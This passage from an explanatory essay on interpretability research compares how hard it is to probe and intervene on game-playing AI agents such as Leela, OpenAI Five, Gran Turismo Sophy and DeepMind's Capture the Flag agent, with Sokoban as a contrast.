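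Another advantage of chess is that a puzzle has a known best line, so Jenner and colleagues knew which future move to look for. Most moments in a video game have many reasonable continuations.

### Hidden information, continuous time and physical skill

*Domain-Level Explainability* lists uncertainty, real-time planning and very large numbers of actions among the features that make agents for strategy games hard to explain. When information is hidden, an agent's decision may depend on something it saw minutes ago. But the researcher can see the whole game and can test whether the agent remembers what it no longer sees. Hidden information is a minor feature of Gran Turismo and most Atari games, so it can't explain the gap between those games and chess.

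Plans are harder to study in Dota 2 than in chess because they unfold over many more steps. A chess move is a clear decision that Leela can make from one position. For OpenAI Five, an attack a minute away is about 450 steps in the future. Changing the agent's hidden state for a single step may have little effect, because the agent can correct itself using new observations. A researcher would probably have to maintain the change over many steps without otherwise disrupting play. Reading facts from the network is easier, since the researcher can label each moment separately.

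The physical skill needed to play a game mainly affects what people can learn from an agent. Gran Turismo Sophy's racing lines, for example, are hard for people to repeat. The need for physical skill doesn't prevent anyone from probing the agent's network or changing the activity inside it.

### Two cases of deeper study

Capture the Flag is played in real time with hidden information, and fast, accurate aim gives players an advantage. DeepMind's probes of its agent still came close to the standard of the AlphaZero concept study, although they covered fewer concepts and lacked a comparison with the raw input.

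DeepMind could also have intervened on the network, because it had access to it and had already found single neurons that responded to important situations. One of these neurons could be switched on or off for several seconds, even during real-time play.

Researchers have explained planning in more detail for an agent that plays the video game Sokoban than for the chess network Leela. In Sokoban, they traced how individual weights build the agent's plan. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how Leela looks ahead.

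Sokoban is a weaker counterexample for the four main games because it has no opponent, hidden information or time pressure, and in these respects it is even simpler than chess. But it does show that researchers can study an agent closely without centuries of theory or a conventional engine for the game, since the Sokoban researchers defined the concepts they needed themselves.
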